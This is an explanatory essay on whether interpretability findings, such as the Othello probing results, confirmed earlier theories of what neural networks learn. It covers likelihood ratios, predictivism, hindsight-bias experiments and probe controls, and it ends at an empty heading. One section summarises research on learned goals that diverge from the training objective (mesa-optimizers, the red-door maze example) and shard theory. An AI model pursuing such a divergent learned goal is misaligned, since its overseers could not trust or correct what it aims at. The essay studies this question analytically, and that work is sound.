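# Hindsight in judging whether interpretability findings confirmed earlier theories of what neural networks learn

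## What is being judged, and what each side expected

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that examines what goes on inside trained neural networks. In one of its best-known results, from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without telling it anything about a board, rules or players. They then found that they could recover the position on the board from the network's internal numbers. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, were impressed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who recounts the episode in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, was not impressed, because she thought that the measuring tool, rather than the network, might have computed the board position. After several follow-up studies, people can cite the same network as evidence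 that sequence prediction produces either a model of the world or a large collection of local rules.

Other findings have had a similar reception. Researchers report that a network contains a model of the world, a goal or a plan, and people who already held opposing views each take the report as support. If their views really implied different things about the network, something has gone wrong. Finding the error requires knowing what the researchers measured and what each side had committed itself to beforehand.

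### Reading a network and changing it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed once training has set them. An interpretability finding is a claim about what a trained network represents or computes, based on examining its internals.

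Nobody can read a list of several hundred activations by eye, so researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to do it. In the Othello case, they recorded the activations and the contents of each square at many points in many games, then trained a probe to predict a square's contents from the activations alone. They tested it on games it had not seen. A linear probe scores each possible answer ("black", "white", "empty") with a weighted sum of the activations $a$, written $w \cdot a + b$, and picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

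Mitchell's doubt came from that extra power. If the activations held only a compressed copy of the moves so far, a linear probe would be too weak to unpack the moves and work out the board, but a strong enough nonlinear probe could learn to do so. Its high score would then be weak evidence about the network.

A linear probe can read information from a network's activations even if the network never uses that information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers make a causal intervention: they change the activations and see whether the output changes as the claimed representation implies. For Othello, they altered the activations so that a square read as belonging to the other player, and the network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. If the predictions had stayed the same, the probe might have found an unused by-product, or the edit might have missed the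 place where the network uses the information.

People disagree more about the words *world model*. At a minimum, a world model is an internal representation of the state of whatever the data describe. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, report having seen heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and they propose a minimal definition. Cut the network in two at some layer, so that $f_1$ takes the input to the activations there and $f_2$ takes those activations to the output. Let $\alpha$ be the process by which the world produces the input, and let $\varphi$ be a simple description of the world, such as the layout of an Othello board. The activations contain a world model if some simple function $g$, for instance a linear probe, satisfies

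$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

In words, reading the activations with $g$ gives the same answer as looking at the world and describing it. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. Their example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single neuron in that network turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased.

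Li and colleagues' definition does not require a network to simulate what would happen if someone acted differently. Perfect performance is not enough to meet it, since a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table without modelling the game. Under Mitchell's stricter definition, a world model should capture something causal and abstract, rather than a large set of statistical associations, and should be easy for the system to use. A network can meet the first definition but not the second, so two people may accept every measurement and still disagree about whether it has a world model.

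### Form, meaning and prediction

Two years before the Othello result, Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* against crediting text-trained systems with understanding, because "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They defined meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ that match an expression $e$ with a communicative intent $i$, where the intent concerns something outside language. A language model is trained only on the expressions, and by their argument no quantity of expressions makes up for the missing intents.

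Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns to predict replies so well that it can pass for one of the speakers in small talk. But it can't build a coconut catapult from instructions, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and it can't help when the speaker at the other end needs a weapon against a bear. In a plainer example, they argued that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, could not be expected to run a program.

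This implied less about network internals than later quarrels suggest. Bender and Koller cited probing findings that text-trained networks encode subject-verb agreement and other grammatical structure. They rejected the objection that neural representations might themselves be meanings, arguing that such representations capture semantic similarity, which only weakly reflects meaning, and would not get the catapult built. But they granted that BERT, a prominent language model of the day, had "probably learned something about meaning", and called what exactly it had learned a very interesting question. So they left room for a good deal of internal structure but denied in advance that it would amount to meaning.

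The observations that Bender and Koller did name were about behaviour. They argued in an appendix that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", but later language models routinely complete such sums. They also wrote that if translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages matched those trained on paired translations, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding, which would let them keep the conclusion.

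The 2020 text can be fairly read in two ways when applied to Othello. On one reading, the moves are form and the board is what they refer to outside that form, so a network that recovers the board from moves alone is evidence against the argument. On the other, randomly generated moves express no communicative intent, so there is no meaning in the defined sense to learn. A defender of the argument can add that a collection containing only legal moves already carries traces of the rules. Bender and Koller had made a similar concession about Java. They noted that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret them would have partial grounding.

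*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and co-authors, 2021) gave the sceptical position its slogan. It described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how these combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". This sounds like a claim about mechanism, and Li and colleagues cite the paper for the view that networks superficially mimic their training data. But Bender and her co-authors were also worried that people impute meaning where there is none and so misjudge synthetic text. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a later response to common misreadings, Bender explains the phrase as one of several attempts to make vivid what large language models do when people use them to synthesize text. The slogan comes with no measurement on activations that would refute it.

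The opposing view is that predicting text well requires modelling what produced it. Its best-known advocate is Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2023), he argued that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) well means understanding the underlying reality that led to it. He was arguing against the suggestion that next-token prediction could match human performance but perhaps never surpass it.

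Sutskever's argument implies that a network that predicts well enough should contain some representation of the process behind the text. He did not specify which parts of the process it would represent, in what form, or how completely. He also set no threshold for "well enough", so if researchers looked for such a representation and found none, a supporter could answer that the network did not yet predict well enough.

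The interview cannot count as a forecast of the Othello paper because it appeared five months later, on 27 March 2023. An earlier conversation, Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand* (2022), discussed the connection between prediction and comprehension and came out on 27 October 2022, the same month as the Othello paper. The general idea is older, since Bender and Koller were already answering versions of it in 2020, but a general idea is weaker than a forecast about a particular kind of network.

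### One objective or many influences

The dispute about goals concerns a different internal structure. A learned goal is an outcome that a trained network's internal computation steers towards, and it may differ from what training rewarded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to navigate mazes and earns reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so the reward fits "reach doors" and "reach red things" equally well. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

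"Risks from Learned Optimization" mainly discusses a special case it calls the mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour therefore cannot establish whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably without searching for anything.

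They also offered a toy model of when training would produce such a network. Suppose an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training can apply $P$ bits of optimization in total (one bit halves the space of candidates). If the finished network does $x$ bits of searching on the spot, and producing a network that can do so uses up $f(x)$ of the training effort, then each situation receives

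$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because training spreads its effort over more situations. But $x$ still applies in full to each one, so varied environments should favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a sketch with many questionable assumptions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) suggests that looking inside many models of the time would reveal "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". It expects mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems, and warns that limited interpretability and the lack of a precise general definition of "optimizer" would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define". The paper comes closest to a forecast about a particular network when it discusses chess. If a straightforward reinforcement-learning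 agent (one that learns from reward, without built-in search) could learn to play well, it "plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search", given reasonable limits on computation. A strong chess network with nothing like search inside it would count against that remark, but failure to find search in a small network from 2019 would count against very little in the paper.

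Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in September 2022, began with human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes these values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, that reinforcement events form. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward circuitry strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Those thoughts then carry more weight in similar situations. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), presented the theory as making predictions about artificial reinforcement learners as well as humans. The natural expectation is that a network will learn a collection of influences, each active in certain contexts, rather than a single objective that governs everything.

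In 2022 shard theory did not precisely define a shard, give a procedure for finding one in a network, or specify how shards combine into a decision. Its proponents also allowed that shards that pursue a goal consistently would tend to gain control over the rest. They could therefore have explained a network with one dominant goal as one in which a single shard had gained control, so it is hard to say what result would have forced them to accept that the theory had failed.

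The two accounts overlap more than their reputations suggest. Pope said on AXRP in 2023 that GPT-4's goal is not to minimize its prediction error, even though training minimized that error. Hubinger and colleagues had likewise stressed that a learned objective can differ from the training objective. If the maze program heads for red things, that doesn't favor either account. They disagree about structure. Hubinger and colleagues described search guided by one represented objective, while shard theory describes several influences that switch on and off with context. But Hubinger and colleagues expected many networks of their day to rely mostly on heuristics, and shard theorists assume that capable agents do some planning, so a mixed finding in a modest network fits both accounts.

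### Having expected it, and saying so afterwards

A prior prediction is a statement, recorded before anyone knows the result, of what researchers will observe and how probable that is. None of the positions above meets this standard. They included no probabilities and were mostly about training or behaviour, not measurements on activations. That is acceptable in a thought experiment or a position paper, and matters only when somebody cites one as having predicted a result.

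A claim that a finding confirmed an earlier theory can go wrong through accommodation, which means fitting a theory to a result already known, by adjusting the theory or choosing among its readings. An example would be deciding only after the Othello paper whether a board counts as "meaning". Bender and Koller's remark about translation makes their thesis harder to refute, but it involves no hindsight, because they published their way of interpreting the result before the result existed.

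Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was. Someone who found two outcomes plausible in 2021 may sincerely remember in 2023 that they leaned towards the one that occurred.

Changing one's mind in response to evidence is neither of these. Mitchell says she was unimpressed by the first Othello paper because nonlinear probes are so powerful. Neel Nanda and collaborators then removed that objection by showing that linear probes work if they label squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Mitchell reports that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the new result and failed. She wrote this account from memory, but it records a doubt that later evidence went against, and hindsight bias would more likely have led her to forget such a doubt than to invent it.

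## How a vague expectation comes to look like a prediction

Bender and Koller, Sutskever, Hubinger's group and the shard theorists all described their expectations without giving probabilities. Such expectations are easy to match to a finding afterwards. Faulty memory is part of the reason, but people who remembered everything they had thought could still go wrong, because the mistake can begin with arithmetic.

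### What a result is worth

The standard measure of how strongly a result favours one theory over another is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result under one theory divided by its probability under the rival. For a result $E$ and theories $A$ and $B$, it is

$$\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)},$$

where $P(E \mid A)$ means the probability of $E$ if $A$ is true. By Bayes' theorem, a person who multiplies their earlier odds on $A$ against $B$ by this ratio gets the odds they should hold once they know the result. A ratio of 1 should change nobody's mind.

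A result that a theory made likely supports it over a rival only if the rival made the result less likely. A theory can also gain support from a result it made improbable, provided that its rival made the result even more improbable.

Suppose researchers are about to examine a network that learned to predict records of train movements, and they want to know whether it represents where the trains are. Camp A thinks such networks learn only surface statistics, while Camp B thinks they learn a model of whatever produced the data. The researchers will try linear and nonlinear probes, then edit the activations to see whether the output changes to match. Before the tests begin, both camps write down probabilities for four possible results.

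| Result | Camp A | Camp B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe can read the trains' positions | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 to 1 for A |
| Only a nonlinear probe can read them | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 for A |
| A linear probe can read them, but edits do not change the output | 0.08 | 0.35 | 4.4 to 1 for B |
| A linear probe can read them, and edits change the output to match | 0.02 | 0.50 | 25 to 1 for B |

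Suppose a linear probe works and the edits do nothing. Camp B gave this result a probability of 0.35 and camp A gave it 0.08, so it favours B by about 4.4 to 1. Someone who started with even odds should now put about 81% on B, and someone who thought A four times as likely as B should now be close to even. Although B thought the edits were more likely to work, the result still supports B because A gave it a much lower probability.

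### Picking the reading afterwards

If each camp had published only an essay, without written probabilities, readers could have interpreted its claim in more than one way. By "surface statistics", camp A might have meant that the network keeps no record of the trains' positions, or that it could keep one as a by-product without using it. Camp B might have used "model" to mean a representation that the network relies on, or just that the positions are encoded somewhere in the network.

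Call a reading $r$, and let $P(r \mid T)$ be the share of confidence that supporters of theory $T$ gave to that reading before the result. The fair probability of the result under the theory is then the weighted average

$$P(E \mid T) = \sum_r P(r \mid T)\, P(E \mid T, r).$$

The weights add up to 1, and an average can't be larger than the largest thing in it:

$$\max_r P(E \mid T, r) \;\geq\; P(E \mid T).$$

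Someone who learns the result and then asks whether it fits the theory will naturally look for the reading of the theory that fits best. In effect, they credit the theory with how well that one reading fits, instead of the average fit across all the readings it allows.

The invented numbers show how much damage this can do. Suppose that in both camps the looser reading gives the actual result a probability of 0.80, and the stricter reading gives it 0.05. The camps differ only in how seriously they took the looser reading beforehand. Camp A gave it 4% of its confidence and camp B gave it 40%:

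$$\text{A: } 0.04 \times 0.80 + 0.96 \times 0.05 = 0.08$$

$$\text{B: } 0.40 \times 0.80 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.35$$

After the result, each camp points to its looser reading and truthfully says that this reading made the result 80% likely, as the table shows. The likelihood ratio becomes $0.80/0.80 = 1$. Both camps feel confirmed, but an undecided observer who accepts both accounts learns nothing from a result that should have raised their confidence in B to 81%. If only camp A does this and camp B keeps to its fair average, the ratio is $0.80/0.35$, about 2.3 to 1 in favour of A, so evidence against A is counted as evidence for it.

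Camp A can now take the looser reading more seriously. Applying Bayes' theorem within the theory, its confidence in that reading should rise from 4% to $0.032/0.08$, or 40%. (Camp B's should rise from 40% to about 91%.) But it would be a mistake to go back and credit the whole theory with the 0.80 that belonged to one reading. Camp A's overall figure was only 0.08 because it put 96% of its confidence on a reading that did badly, and switching to the maximum ignores that weighting.

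One can check for this by adding up a theory's after-the-fact probabilities for the four results. If, for each result, some reading of the theory would have made it 80% likely, the total is 3.2. The results exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and nobody could have stated those figures in advance. In practice, one can ask what the theory's supporters would have said if the edits had worked, or if no probe had worked. If they could have claimed those results as confirmation too, their claim that this result confirms the theory is weak.

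One objection is that an essay doesn't contain weights for its possible readings. The writer may never have noticed that the words had two readings, let alone divided their confidence between them. Without weights, we can work out only a range rather than a fair average. If each essay has one reading that gives the result a probability of 0.05 and another that gives it 0.80, the ratio could be anything from 16 to 1 for A to 16 to 1 for B. It is then sensible to conclude that the result doesn't yet bear on either essay. A critic who picks the stricter reading afterwards and declares the theory refuted makes the same mistake as a supporter who picks the reading that fits and declares it confirmed.

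A few members of camp A may have held the looser reading all along and so expected what happened, but it is a mistake to credit the whole camp with their success.

Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues point out in *The Preregistration Revolution* that researchers can present many different outcomes as support for a vague prediction. They give the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved was the most relevant. If the treatment does nothing, and each of five independent measures has a 5% chance of showing a false benefit, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. A theory of what networks learn can leave researchers the same freedom if it uses terms like "meaning", "world model" or "goal", because each covers several things that someone could measure.

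### Whether it matters that the theory came first

The likelihood ratio depends on how probable the theory makes the result, and that probability is the same whether someone wrote the theory down before or after the experiment. Yet most people are more impressed by a prediction than by an explanation given afterwards. In the philosophy of science, *predictivism* is the view that they are right to be more impressed, and Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* sets out several versions of it.

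Those who reject predictivism often hold that confirmation is a purely logical relation between a theory and the evidence. As Choi recounts, the philosopher Jarrett Leplin doubted that a theorist's hopes, expectations or intentions could affect how well the evidence supports a theory. Alan Musgrave illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle. One scientist builds a theory to fit two sets of data. Another independently arrives at the same theory from only one of the sets, and it turns out to fit the other. The set that only the first scientist used seems to support the second scientist's theory but not the first's, although the theories are identical.

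Whether a finding came before or after a theory is, by itself, a poor guide to whether it confirms the theory. Well before Einstein devised general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newtonian physics allows. Physicists still counted the orbit as strong confirmation of his theory. The usual explanation is that Einstein did not use the orbit to build the theory. Ronald Giere took this idea to an extreme, holding that facts built into a hypothesis provide no evidence for it because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

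John Worrall asked whether the theorist needed the data to build the theory, rather than whether the theorist happened to use them. This partly solves Musgrave's puzzle, since whether the data were needed doesn't depend on who was looking at them. Worrall also separated support for a general theory from support for one version of it. If a general theory leaves some quantity open and scientists read its value off the data, those data support that value, given the theory, but not the theory itself. In the train example, camp A's essay left open whether a network might store the positions without using them. If the camp settles that point by looking at the result, the result supports the looser version of the essay over the stricter one, but it doesn't support the essay as a whole.

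Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a different reason for caution in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). A curve with enough adjustable parameters can overfit, meaning that it passes through every point in a data set, including those that are only noise, and then does badly on new data. Hitchcock and Sober imagined one scientist who fits a theory to all the data and another who fits a theory to part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. The correct prediction is evidence that the second scientist did not overfit, and there is no comparable evidence about the first.

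On their account, prediction is valuable as a sign of something else, and sometimes the sign is unnecessary. If we know how both scientists worked, and both guarded against needless complexity, the one who used all the data may well have the better theory. The Akaike information criterion is one such guard. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model assigns to the data, then subtracts $k$, the number of adjustable parameters. The best-fitting version is the maximum, as in the train example, and subtracting $k$ corrects for choosing it after seeing the data. A theory stated in prose has no countable parameters, so nobody can calculate the correction.

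Choi retells a related, earlier argument by Patrick Maher about a coin. Peter correctly predicts 99 tosses in a row. Adel watches the same 99 tosses and reports the results. Both then say that the next toss will land heads. Most people would trust Peter almost completely and give Adel's claim a probability of one half, though the two accounts of all 100 tosses are identical. Peter's record, unlike Adel's, shows that he has a reliable method. Choi adds that a record of successes can mislead if we don't see the failures. This is a danger with informal expectations about AI, because people tend to quote only the old remarks that came true.

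In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Deborah Mayo argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. She does not require that the claim come before the data. A teacher who calculates a class's average exam score uses the same scores to arrive at the claim and to support it, yet the claim is very unlikely to be wrong. A theory fails Mayo's standard if its supporters would have found a suitable reading for any result, however well the chosen reading fits. She also objects to judging evidence by likelihoods alone, because the likelihood ratio can be the same whether a result came from a single planned test or a search through dozens.

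These views differ on how much credit to give a theory that someone fixed but never published. A researcher might work out in 2021, in a private notebook, exactly what probes would find in a certain kind of network, and other people might run the experiment in 2022 and find it. Those who think that only the logical relation between theory and result counts would give the theory full credit, with or without the notebook. Worrall would also give it full credit, because the researcher did not need the result to construct the theory. Mayo would count it strongly in the theory's favour that it could have failed the test, but anyone assessing the claim would want to know whether the researcher had written down ten other theories in other notebooks.

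Hitchcock and Sober's argument, like Maher's, makes the credit depend on what an observer can find out. An observer who can confirm the notebook's date has good evidence that the researcher did not fit the theory to the result, while one who can't is in the same position as with Adel.

The dispute is partly about whether "support" means a relation between a theory and the data or a reason for a particular audience to believe the theory. When someone claims after an interpretability finding to have expected it, the audience has to decide whether the finding gives them a reason to believe that person's theory. Even if Worrall is right that data can fully support an unpublished theory, the audience still has to establish that the theory was fixed before the finding, which is one argument for preregistration.

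### What people believe they expected

Anyone calculating a likelihood ratio after the event has to recall or reconstruct the probability that a theory assigned to the result beforehand. In his essay *Hindsight bias*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the test of a model is how much probability it assigned to what happened, and that hindsight leads people to overestimate this probability.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they probably knew little about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage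 with an added sentence that presented one outcome as true. Each group received a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. Fischhoff ran this experiment six times, with four different events.

In all 24 of his comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher average probability than students who had read no report of the outcome. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. In one group of English-speaking students, the average probability given to a British victory was 33.8% without a report and 57.2% with a report that the British had won. False reports also raised the estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory an average probability of 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who had no report.

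The reports also changed which facts the students thought important. One sentence in the passage stated that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Hebrew-speaking students rated its relevance on a seven-point scale. Those who believed that the British had won gave it 5.78 on average, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Similarly, people who go back to an old paper about neural networks could easily see the sentence that fits the new finding as the paper's main point and the qualifications around it as minor.

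Higher estimates aren't necessarily a mistake, because an outcome can teach people something about how such wars go, and they may reasonably revise their view of what was likely. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students, who had also read one of the outcomes as true, to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average increase was still 9.2 points, and estimates were higher in 13 of 16 comparisons. He asked another 94 students to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not, and their guesses were higher in 14 of 16 comparisons. Scientists make the same kind of judgment as the 80 students when they say "we would have predicted that", and the same kind as the 94 when they say "anyone who read our paper at the time would have predicted that".

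People also misremember real predictions. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974) reports that they remembered higher probabilities than they had stated for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not.

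Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people fit an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it, without noticing the change, and so can't return to what they thought before. This would also explain why, in later experiments, people who had been told about the bias and urged to avoid it still showed it.

### Judging experiments after seeing the results

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, ran three experiments on how people judge scientific results rather than wars and state visits. All the participants read how certain studies worked. Some also learned the results, while others considered the same results as possibilities. Those who had learned the results found them less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce them again. Slovic and Fischhoff wrote that people tended to believe they "knew all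 along what the experiments would find".

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated experiments from both papers with large samples. For the experiment in which Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, it found an average effect of $d = 0.60$ with 890 participants, where $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation. For the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments on scientific results, it found $d = 0.40$ with 608 participants. If the answers follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.40 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the result will rate it as more expected than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

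However, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, preregistered a direct replication of the same 1975 experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they combined all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was only $d = 0.12$. Pinto (2024) also reported a null result, but in wording so close to theirs that the two reports may describe the same data. The original studies and Chen and colleagues provide good support for the direction of the effect, but its size seems to vary a great deal with the population and the materials.

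Hardly any of these participants had a theory of their own to defend. Researchers who do might show a larger bias because their reputation is at stake, or a smaller one because they know the subject well and can look up what they wrote. These experiments don't show which. Physicians show the bias when they judge diagnoses after learning the correct answer, so knowing the subject doesn't remove it.

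Fischhoff's figures give a rough guide to how much hindsight bias alone could change the train example. He calculated that reporting an outcome multiplied the odds people gave it by 1.96 on average. If both camps' remembered probabilities are inflated by this much, camp A's 0.08 becomes about 0.15 and camp B's 0.35 becomes about 0.51. The ratio falls from 4.4 to about 3.5, still clearly in B's favour. Fischhoff also found that less likely outcomes received a larger boost, with multipliers from 1.2 to 3.5 across the 24 cases. If camp A gets the largest multiplier and camp B the smallest, the ratio is still about 1.7 to 1 for B.

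Camp A would have to multiply its odds by 46 to get from 0.08 to 0.80. Memory errors of the size Fischhoff measured would change the odds by far less. Picking a favourable reading makes the whole change in one step, and hindsight bias then makes that reading feel like the one the camp had in mind all along.

### Imagining the opposite result

Slovic and Fischhoff also tested a remedy. Making people consider how the research could have turned out differently reduced the effect, but even participants who had to explain how the opposite result could have come about still saw the actual result as more predictable than did people who had never learned it.

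A more recent study, *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023), gives mixed evidence on how much this helps. The researchers showed summaries of four psychological studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 psychology students. Some participants did not learn the results, some did, and some also received an explanation of them. Everyone then explained how a different result might have come about, before rating how surprising the actual result was and how likely it was to recur. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that knowing a result would make it seem less surprising and more likely to recur, but they found little sign of either effect.

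Munnich and colleagues speculate that imagining the alternative had already removed the bias. Their design can't confirm this because every participant did the exercise. These summaries might also have produced little bias without it.

Thinking about alternative outcomes can backfire if people overdo it. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and others (2002) that returned to the Gurkha war. Participants who had to produce two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to see it as more likely, but those who had to produce ten came to see it as less likely, apparently because they ran out of good reasons and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was unlikely. Someone deciding whether a theory predicted a probe result would probably do best to write down only one or two ways the opposite result could have occurred, and then check whether the theory would have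 accommodated that result too.

By contrast, explanations made findings seem more obvious in a 1995 study by Wong, which Munnich and colleagues also summarize. Participants read either the real finding of a study on teaching or its opposite, sometimes with an explanation. Theories supply explanations, so a reader who sees an interpretability finding alongside a fluent account of why shard theory or next-token prediction leads to it may find it more obvious than the theory alone would have made it.

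### Old words and new hypotheses

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for a habit of writing that these errors encourage. A researcher finds an interesting pattern, thinks of a hypothesis that explains it, and writes the paper as if the hypothesis had come first. Choi describes this as accommodation disguised as prediction. It misleads readers, who will suppose that the data could have refuted a hypothesis that was made to fit them. Thinking of the hypothesis late does no harm in itself, and a good deal of science starts that way.

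Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) stress in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* that HARKing can happen unintentionally, through hindsight bias among other things. Nosek and colleagues likewise note that researchers who see a study's outcome may misremember its original purpose as closer to what they found. Lange and colleagues write about research on methods, including machine learning methods. After surveying 115 articles in biostatistics, they conclude that most published studies of methods are exploratory, even when they look like tests of a hypothesis fixed in advance.

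The usual check for HARKing is to ask whether the hypothesis existed before the data. Disputes over interpretability findings often involve a variant that is harder to catch, in which the hypothesis was published before the data but people chose how to read it afterwards. The date of Bender and Koller's paper, for example, doesn't settle whether a board position counts as "meaning". It is easier to see what would count against Hubinger and colleagues' remark about chess and tree search, but people who examine a chess network still have to agree on what counts as "something like" a search, preferably before they look.

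## What a probe score can and cannot confirm

In the train example, one possible result was that a linear probe can read the trains' positions. But real experiments produce a score, such as 97% accuracy, and someone has to decide whether that is high enough to count as reading the positions. Even 97% means little if a probe would score nearly as high on a network that doesn't track the trains.

A probe can score well for several reasons that have little to do with the claimed representation. The probe may compute the answer itself. The answer may be obvious from the input, so the network didn't need to compute it. The network may contain the information without using it. Or the probe may detect a different feature that usually occurs with the claimed one. Researchers have a check for each problem, but a probe can pass one check and fail another.

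### Probes that learn the task themselves

Mitchell suspected that the nonlinear probe in the first Othello paper had itself computed the board. Three years before that paper, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by itself, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Probes could use these numbers to identify a word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags, with about 97% accuracy.

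Hewitt and Liang then made up a control task. They drew a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so that "dog" might count as a preposition throughout. ELMo had no reason to learn these tags. A probe could get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They called the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

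$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The nonlinear probe's score alone can't rule out that it memorized the real tags, though these results don't prove that it did. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, one nonlinear probe scored slightly higher with random answers (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

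Making the probe smaller helped. When Hewitt and Liang cut the nonlinear probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the probe still scored 97.2% on real tags, but its score on random tags fell to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably help.

The choice between accuracy and selectivity can reverse a conclusion. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 versus 26.0). Theorists who had disagreed about which layer represents grammar better could each cite the measure that favored their layer.

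Other researchers accept the need for controls but dispute this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task doesn't resemble language. In English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by simply memorizing each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it looked like the worst probe in the comparison, but the researchers' other experiments suggested the opposite. They questioned whether a random task tests the probe alone. Each random tag depends on the word, so activations that preserve the word's identity make the task easier.

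A control is most useful when it targets the shortcut that a particular probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

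### A map of the world

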